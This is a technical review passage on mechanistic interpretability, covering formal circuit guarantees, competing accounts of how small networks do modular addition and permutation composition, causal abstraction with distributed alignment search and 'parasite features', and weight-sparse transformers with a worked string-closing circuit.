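All these tests use a finite set of prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove limits on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They offer three guarantees:

- **Input robustness.** For every input within a set distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's. The rest of the network has fixed replacement values.
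- **Patching robustness.** On the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for any replacement values that the network can produce from a given region of inputs.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no unnecessary parts. The weakest version requires only that removing some one component would break the circuit, and the strongest that no smaller circuit would pass.

To prove input robustness, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use software to bound the difference between their outputs. They tested the method on image classifiers and a network that helps steer aircraft on a runway. The smallest had 8 convolutional filters (units that detect a pattern across an image) and the largest had 72. A network for recognising handwritten digits had 31 neurons.

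For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01 and the output by up to 2 logits. Only 19.2% of the circuits from an ordinary search met this standard. All the certified circuits did, but they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of less than a second. When the pixels could change by up to 0.05, the certified circuits needed an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so a demanding guarantee can leave almost no neurons to exclude. Each guarantee also covered only three images and the allowed changes to them. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art models.

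Their theory also explains a weakness of deleting components one at a time. Suppose three components each output the same value x, between 0 and 1, and the network computes the first minus the second plus the third. Deleting any one of them changes the output, so a search like ACDC keeps all three. But the first two cancel, so deleting both would leave the output unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components never breaks a working circuit, a one-at-a-time search ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without breaking it. They show that this condition holds when a circuit must pass both robustness tests at once, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of values from the patching region counts as possible. The last requirement is demanding because the components of a real network depend on one another, so the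 values in many mixtures never occur together.

Even this form of minimality doesn't make a circuit unique. One of their examples is a network of six components whose outputs combine by XOR. One component outputs B, two output A, two output A XOR B, and one always outputs 0, so the whole network computes B. The component that outputs B is enough by itself, and so is any pair of one A component and one A XOR B component. That gives five circuits from which no component can be removed. Choosing the smallest would leave one, but the other four compute the same output on every input.

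## Modular addition: one task, two proposed algorithms

Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by p, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and researchers can run them on every possible input. Researchers still disagree about which algorithm the networks use, and part of the disagreement is about which algorithms the attention layer rules out.

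### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and generalised to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking. According to their analysis of the weights and activations, the network works in three steps.

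1. It encodes each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a logit of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

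With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2 and 0.62 for its neighbours, 1 and 3, so a little noise could change the answer. Adding the logits from frequencies 2 and 3 gives the correct answer a total of 3 and every other answer −0.5.

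The trained network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of their cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Averaging the points

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues call this rotation method the Clock algorithm and describe a rival, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the same circle but averages the two points. The table shows all pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, at frequency 1.

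| Inputs | Angle after rotation | Direction of the average | Distance of the average from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 103° | 51° | 1.00 |
| 0 + 2 | 103° | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 103° | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 + 6 | 103° | 231° | 0.22 |

Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the averages for that answer lie along it on both sides of the centre. The area around each line forms two opposite slices of the pizza. To find the answer, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the average is on and double its angle.

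The MLP can do both with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For an average at angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so a few absolute values roughly double the angle. The logit for an answer c is then about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the rotation algorithm's logit. The first factor is small when the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, as 3 and 6 are. Other frequencies can make up for this. For example, 3 and 6 are next to each other at frequency 2, which raises the first factor from 0.22 to 0.90. When Zhong and colleagues restricted an averaging network to one frequency, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between the inputs.

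### What the attention layer permits

Rotation requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, so it can produce these products if the weights depend on one input and the values on the other. With constant weights, a head can only add or average its inputs. Constant attention therefore rules out any explanation in which the attention layer adds the angles, whatever the network has learned.

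But it doesn't rule out the rotation algorithm's logits. When p is an odd prime, no two pairs have the same average unless they differ only in order. A wide enough MLP could therefore compute the exact sum from the average and remove the extra factor. Trainable attention doesn't rule out averaging either, because the network can learn nearly constant weights.

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention between these extremes in networks that add modulo 59. They replaced the learned attention matrix M with

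M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention).

"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings, and it should be close to 1 if the network averages them. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. A typical network with constant attention scored 0.99 for gradient symmetricity and 0.17 for distance irrelevance, and one with ordinary attention scored 0.33 and 0.85.

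Networks with a low attention rate mostly appeared to use averaging, and those with a high rate mostly appeared to use rotation. The switch from averaging to rotation came at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers suggest that width helps the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers at any width. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used rotation at some frequencies and averaging at others. The attention rate changed how likely each algorithm was, but a researcher couldn't use it to rule out either one.

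Gradient symmetricity is a weak test when attention is constant. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, their gradients are identical whatever the MLP does next, so a high score partly reflects the architecture. The comparison also covers only networks whose embeddings form circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. In others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later work.

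### Were they ever two algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that rotation and averaging are two ways of carrying out the same strategy. This strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5, it must be 11.

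A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, so in their account each neuron responds to a range of answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Only the correct answer fits the ranges at every frequency. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, by their formula, four random frequencies are enough for the correct answer to lead by more than 10% of its logit at least half the time. For a modulus a thousand times larger, nine are enough.

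This account still allows for two different circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that rotation doesn't arise in practice. They model what each first-layer MLP neuron receives, before the ReLU, as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron has learned. They prove that if the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the neurons' inputs form the same disc as averaging. If the shifts are independent, they form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps a and b separate.

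The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two had attention, either constant or trainable. The other two had none, and either added the embeddings or placed them side by side. In the designs with attention, the two shifts were mostly equal or close. On a measure of the difference between two distributions, these designs were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while the designs without attention were 0.26 to 0.29 apart. The researchers also found the averaging disc in a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of rotation.

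The theorem alone can't settle the dispute, because it assumes a model of a neuron that excludes rotation. A neuron whose input is a rotated point receives cos(w(a + b) + φ), which can't be written as a term in a plus a term in b. The case against rotation therefore depends on how well this neuron model fits, and it fits most first-layer neurons well. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in networks with trainable attention contain an additional term in a + b, so attention does some multiplying. The older measures still partly separate the two designs, especially gradient symmetricity, on which they differ by 0.78.

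The original evidence for rotation doesn't decide between the two algorithms either. If a network followed the pizza formula exactly, a sum of cosines like the one Nanda and colleagues fitted could explain only 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in its logits. Theirs explained 95%, which counts against the simplest form of averaging. But Zhong and colleagues found additional circles in an averaging network that partly cancel the formula's extra factor. At the right strength, such circles could raise the explained variance to about 99%.

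Whether the two explanations belong to one equivalence class depends on the tests. Both give the right answers, so accuracy can't separate them, but they predict different logits, so a network that exactly follows one formula doesn't follow the other. Trained networks don't exactly follow either formula. Those with ordinary attention seem to do mostly averaging, with some multiplication by the attention layer, so the old labels probably exaggerate how different the networks are.

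Three papers from 2026 still describe the task in different ways. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* presents the standard transformer as using the Clock algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* cites the Pizza algorithm as proof that the task has several solutions, and also cites the work that unifies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses networks that add the embeddings first. In these networks, each neuron's output is biased, but the biases largely cancel when the neurons' frequencies and shifts are varied enough.

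A large language model may use a different method altogether. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary base-10 addition and then converts the sum to a cycle of a given length, such as 7, 12 or 24.

### The same dispute about permutations

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set. Another group operation combines two reorderings of five items by doing one after the other. The 120 possible reorderings form the group S₅. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation algorithm to such groups. In its account, a network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues.

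In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are sets of related permutations, such as the 24 that send item 1 to place 5. A neuron adds a number for the first input to a number for the second, and the two numbers cancel when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset. Testing all 25 combinations of item and place identifies the combined permutation.

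In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of both numbers also didn't change accuracy, but reversing only one reduced it to zero, as the researchers expected. They argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well.

The architecture doesn't favour either account. Each neuron adds a contribution from each input before applying ReLU, so the network can't multiply the inputs before that step. Both accounts are consistent with this constraint because in both, the ReLU step combines the inputs.

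Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure both accounts had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, which the researchers call a ρ-set. In one common case for S₅, the ρ-set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from a ρ-set has the properties both earlier studies observed, and any neuron input with both properties comes from a ρ-set.

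This also explains why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices more often than another. The more common family needs a ρ-set of at least five vectors, while the other needs at least ten. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the minimum is 25 neurons for the more common family and 100 for the other. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines more generally whether networks learn the basic matrix families of any finite group during training.

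### Judging an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues compared explanations using Gross, Agrawal and colleagues' method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The proof tests whether the explanation accounts for the network's correct answers, whereas Hadad and colleagues' certificates limit how far a circuit can differ from the full network.

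1. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each input, it calculates a minimum lead for the correct answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates how much of that lead the differences between the real and idealised networks could remove.
4. It counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than this amount. The real network must get these right.

The result is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a poor explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 inputs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation also has to make the proof faster. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

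Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and obtained these average results:

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-sets, only the 55% of networks without known deviations | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The ρ-set proof's average guarantee was 50.4% because it guaranteed close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. They claim to understand only about half the networks, although all the networks show the patterns that the two earlier studies reported.

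A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the explanation doesn't specify many details of the weights and the proof has to assume the worst case for each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a low one is against it.

Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on a network that can't work by cosets and got results in the same direction, so passing those tests only weakly supports the coset explanation.

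Compact proofs are also hard to extend to larger networks. Gross and colleagues say a major obstacle is that small errors with no pattern add up through the calculation.

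## Causal abstraction: when the permitted mapping decides the answer

The dispute over modular addition is partly about what it means for a network to use one algorithm rather than another. Causal abstraction gives a general definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to the same output. To find the matching change, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. If they allow any map, the test rules out almost no algorithms.

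### One swap on an equality task

Suppose the input is four digits, and the task is to decide whether the digits match in both pairs or in neither. For 5, 5, 2, 7 the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network for this kind of task. In a version adapted for digits, the first layer has four neurons:

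h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum d = h₁ + h₂ is the difference between the first two digits, and e = h₃ + h₄ is the difference between the last two. The later layers compute |d − e| − 0.99(d + e), and the network outputs yes if the result is zero or less.

To test whether h₁ and h₂ carry the variable "the first pair is equal", a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then repeats the base run with the values of h₁ and h₂ copied from the source run.

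| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 5, 5, 2, 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0.05 | no |
| Source: 3, 8, 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 | 0.05 | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | −9.9 | yes |

Each input on its own gives the answer "no". After the swap, the algorithm has "unequal" for both pairs and answers "yes". The network also answers "yes", so the swap counts as a success in the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

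Here each variable has its own neurons, so no alignment map is needed. In a trained network, a variable is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. The alignment map φ then re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and applies the inverse of φ to recover ordinary activations. Because φ is invertible, the network runs exactly as before when nothing is swapped.

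### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and other researchers introduced, learns the map from examples.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of coordinates that each variable will occupy.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the researcher runs the algorithm with the variable swapped and records its answer.
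3. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the same swaps in the network produce those answers. The network's own weights stay frozen.
4. The researcher measures IIA on pairs that weren't used in training.

The original DAS uses only rotations, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons. It therefore assumes linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues report that, for a network trained on the equality task, earlier work couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but the variables could be matched after a rotation.

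The map is trained to make swaps succeed. A high IIA could therefore mean that the map identifies a variable the network uses, or that the map is flexible enough to produce the right answers itself.

### If any map is allowed, every algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues had already found several algorithms with perfect IIA in a single XOR network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove something much stronger. If the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

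1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Two different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
3. From every layer, each possible answer is reachable, meaning that some activations would make the network give it.
4. The algorithm's steps can be assigned to neurons in an order that agrees with the order of the layers, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
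5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, which are the ones DAS uses.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Only countably many activation vectors can occur in a layer, while each coordinate can take any real value, so it is possible to choose new coordinates that each identify the whole input alone. Every coordinate then determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, including variables the network never uses.

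A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, usually into a combination that no ordinary run produces. The inverse of the map can send such a combination to any activations not already assigned to another one. In the digit example, one coordinate would identify 3, 8, 4, 4 and the others 5, 5, 2, 7. The algorithm's answer for this combination is yes, so the inverse sends it to unused activations that make the network output yes. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. So the map acts as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and the rest of the network only turns them into outputs.

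The fourth assumption already includes layer order, so the theorem doesn't cover algorithms whose steps don't fit the network's layers. All the algorithms that do fit can get a perfect score. Adding layer order as a hard constraint therefore doesn't help a researcher choose between them.

The theorem describes an idealised network. A single 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it can't identify every possible text. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples.

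### Maps that fit untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice. They first trained small networks on a version of the equality task in which each of the four items is a vector of four numbers. They compared three kinds of map: one that uses individual neurons as they are, a linear one like the one in DAS, and a non-linear one made from an invertible neural network.

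With linear maps, the IIA for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, but with the non-linear map it was close to perfect in all three layers. The apparent location of the equality variables therefore depended on the choice of map, and a researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that they are in the earlier layers. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights in the best of five runs.

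One algorithm that was hard to fit copies the first item and computes the answer from it and the other inputs in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every map, which is about chance on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, because further experiments suggested that the activations do contain the first item.

They then studied indirect object identification, the task whose circuit Wang and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2 small. The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person introduced, and it outputs the other name. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters by swapping values in the middle layer.

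Only the 160M and 410M models had learned the task, but with a non-linear map, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The fully trained 31M and 70M models could also be aligned with the algorithm, although they scored lower than their untrained versions. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. These alignments are possible because a swap uses the map to write new activations into the network, and those activations can contain the answer.

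For the 410M model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test at many points in training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

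### Training as a control

The untrained networks are the kind of control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. If an explanation fits them as well as it fits the trained network, its score is not evidence of what the network learned. In the 410M model, the eight-layer map fails this control completely, while the linear map passes.

The failed control doesn't rule out the algorithm. The trained 410M model may well keep track of the order of the names, but the eight-layer map would score almost perfectly either way, so its score isn't evidence for or against the algorithm. The researcher can still test the same algorithm with a simpler map.

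Passing the control is also limited evidence, since it shows only that training made the variable easier to reach with that kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do part of the task. They are inclined to see the 410M results as support for linear encoding, but say they can't justify this formally.

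Nothing in the architecture requires a network to store its variables linearly, so a search that allows only linear maps may miss some of them. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence in "onion" form, where a vector's direction identifies the symbol and its length gives the position. They also note that nobody has yet shown a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. This justifies trying linear maps first but only weakly supports ruling out non-linear ones.

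Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. A complex probe can learn a task by itself, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who use causal abstraction now face the same choice, and suggest making it case by case.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

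Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can make two unrelated parts of a network look like a single variable.

Their main example is a made-up English rule in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number ("the man is" but "the woman are"). We can start with a language model that handles verbs correctly and add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output.

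Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb, which becomes plural when the value along that direction is above zero. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular and have a value of −0.2, so their activations for gender and number are (−1, −0.2) and (1, −0.2). If the map uses a single coordinate at 45° to both the gender and number directions, swapping its value from "the woman" into "the man" adds (1, 1) to the activations for "the man" and gives (0, 0.8). The value for number is now above zero, so the model writes "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

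*Parasite Features* gives this kind of false variable its name. It needs a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction, which changes the output. If a linear map swaps one coordinate, the new activations are

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same. In other linear maps they can differ, so the map can read gender and write mostly to number, with as much amplification as it needs.

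Let k be the size of the push along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever some k satisfies

(m + t) / 2s < k < g / v

Here t is the threshold for changing the output, m is the largest value of ordinary inputs along the steering direction, and g is the smallest distance between an ordinary input and the threshold. Each group is at least s from the midpoint between the groups, and v is the largest difference between two inputs in the same group. The push must be large enough to change the output when the source is from the other group, but small enough to leave it unchanged when both inputs are from the same group. The two directions can be unrelated. Rotations can't amplify, so they need stricter conditions, but the researchers prove that they can also produce parasites.

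### Parasites in trained models

In experiments with real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies another linear transformation to two of the coordinates. The researchers didn't need to add a gender neuron, because the models already represent gender.

In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number more strongly than rotations did. The effect also appeared in other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best map scored 2.83 on a logarithmic measure of how far the swap shifts the odds towards the intended verb (about a 17-fold change), while the best rotation scored 2.03 (about 8-fold). In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation scored slightly higher than the more flexible map, 2.53 against 2.46. Ordinary DAS may therefore find parasites too, although the researchers leave this open.

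The rule in the gender example can be rejected without a swap, because the model writes "the woman is" when left alone. The training examples also avoided this conflict, because a swap between two subjects of the same gender was meant to change nothing. The example still shows that swaps can mislead a researcher who doesn't check the model's ordinary output.

Two-digit addition is a more serious case because the proposed rule is correct. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model has a variable for this carry. If it does, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. With the slightly more flexible maps, the swaps worked well, and they worked best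 in layer 20. A researcher could easily have reported finding the carry.

Three checks suggest that they hadn't:

- **Changing the target.** The researchers trained new maps to make the carry signal change the answer by some other number, from 1 to 9. All of them worked at least 96.6% of the time. Since no rule of addition says that a carry changes the answer by 7, success with 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable.
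- **Removing the coordinates.** Without the two coordinates that the map had found, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random ones left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model therefore barely needs these coordinates, although self-repair could hide some of the damage.
- **Mapping the outputs.** The researchers moved activations to many points in the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For a real variable, verb number controlled by the subject's number, ordinary singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasites, ordinary inputs lay in a neutral region. The two groups differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

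These checks are evidence against the particular variable found with the map, but the researchers point out that the model may still have a carry variable in a non-linear form.

Knowledge of the training data helps in only one of these cases. In English, the subject's gender is independent of the verb's number, so a competent model does not need to connect them. *Parasite Features* treats this independence as a sign that a variable joining them is false. For addition, the same reasoning supports the proposed variable, because a carry changes the tens digit.

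### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem in 2024, which they called an interpretability illusion. It occurs when the swapped direction combines one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with a dormant one that can change the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. They considered the result unfaithful because the swap relies on information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

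Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied that this isn't enough to make a variable false. A network may store a variable along a direction that later layers read only in part. Swapping the whole variable also changes the part those layers ignore, even if the network does use the variable. Wu and colleagues also suggested that some of the illusions came from the way Makelov and colleagues evaluated the swaps.

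If the reply is right, requiring that the swap not touch anything the network doesn't use would be a bad hard constraint, because it could exclude real variables. Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead base their objection on parasites, in which both directions may be active and useful in ordinary runs, but the network doesn't use one to control the other. They regard the 2024 illusions as a special case. Their argument avoids the problem Wu and colleagues raised, but it requires a way to tell that two directions are unrelated, and they offer only sufficient conditions for this.

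### Changes of coordinates that preserve meaning

Two maps can use different coordinates and still describe the same variable. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes of coordinates preserve every abstraction whose concepts each correspond to one block of coordinates. They assume that a correct abstraction of this kind is already known.

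Every abstraction survives an invertible change inside a block, followed by any reordering of the coordinates that keeps track of which ones belong to which block. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction. For example, suppose two bits x₁ and x₂ are separate concepts, and we replace them with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁. The first concept also depends on both new coordinates, so it no longer has a block to itself.

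Two searches that find the same block but describe its interior differently have therefore not found rival explanations. In a small test on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues trained 11 autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. They kept the five that did this accurately and transferred edits of whole blocks from one to the other four. The edited outputs had errors of at most 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

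The result can't show whether the original blocks were right. A parasite would keep its apparent meaning under the same changes of coordinates.

### What an abstraction can establish

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. In their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and a minimal definition that permits all maps is useful. Even a strange map gives a researcher real control, because the researcher can use it to set each variable separately and get the output the algorithm would produce. They compare the theorem to older arguments in philosophy that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation.

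Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit for the equality task that never checks whether the second pair is equal. One part checks the first pair, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The second pair is equal exactly when these two results agree, so an invertible change of variables turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm. However, changing one variable in the algorithm can require replacing two parts of the circuit at once. They are inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm, but that the algorithm may be a poor explanation of how the circuit works.

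They think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. For example, a child who uses the two-step algorithm to solve the equality task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down.

The maps for indirect object identification fail a test of this kind. IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. But parasites can pass such a test. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the subject of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the review positive or negative. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training set, making the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

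Predicting the model's ordinary answers is a better test for that parasite, because the false rule implies that the model will call an impressive breakfast negative. This test doesn't help with the carry, because the rule for carrying correctly predicts the model's answers. For the carry, a researcher has to rely on checks inside the network.

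## Weight-sparse transformers: building the constraint into training

A standard transformer has so many connections that its architecture rules out few explanations. Researchers can rule out most explanations from the start by training a network in which most connections don't exist. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, with language models trained on Python code.

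### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Each model starts dense, with no weights forced to zero, and usually reaches its target sparsity halfway through training. The researchers choose how many weights remain, but training determines which ones, since a zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

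Because training sets many weights to exactly zero, the finished model is known to lack those connections. If the weight from a channel to a neuron is zero, the neuron can't read that channel directly on any input, and any explanation that needs this connection is wrong. One part of the model, a table that maps the current token directly to the logits, stays dense and handles common token pairs. A researcher who forgets about the table could wrongly exclude explanations that depend on it.

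Gao and colleagues search for circuits made of units much smaller than whole attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark.

For each task, the pruning method searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss. It learns masks by gradient descent, as edge pruning does, but it removes nodes instead of edges and minimizes task loss instead of matching the full model's output. Removed nodes stay frozen at their average value over the training data. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

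### Closing a string

In Python, a string must close with the same quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The tokeniser treats an opening bracket and the mark after it as one token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit for closing the string has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive on both opening tokens. It writes to channel 985, which serves as a quote detector.
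2. Another neuron in the same MLP is positive on `("` and negative on `('`. It writes to channel 460, which records the type of quote.
3. In layer 10, head 82 uses the quote detector as its key. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote.
4. The same head uses the quote type as its value and copies it to the last token, where it determines the prediction.

| Signal | String opens with `("` | String opens with `('` |
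|---|---|---|
| Quote detector (key) | positive | positive |
| Quote type (value) | positive | negative |
| Where head 82 attends | the opening token | the opening token |
| What it copies | positive | negative |
| Prediction | `")` | `')` |

The description treats the query as a constant, and the researchers checked this on both the task and ordinary code. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

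The two neurons, the key channel, and the value channel have a total of 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, a single neuron would have 4,096 edges. The zero weights therefore make the search much easier, but 41 edges still allow about 2.2 trillion subsets, so choosing the nine requires experiments.

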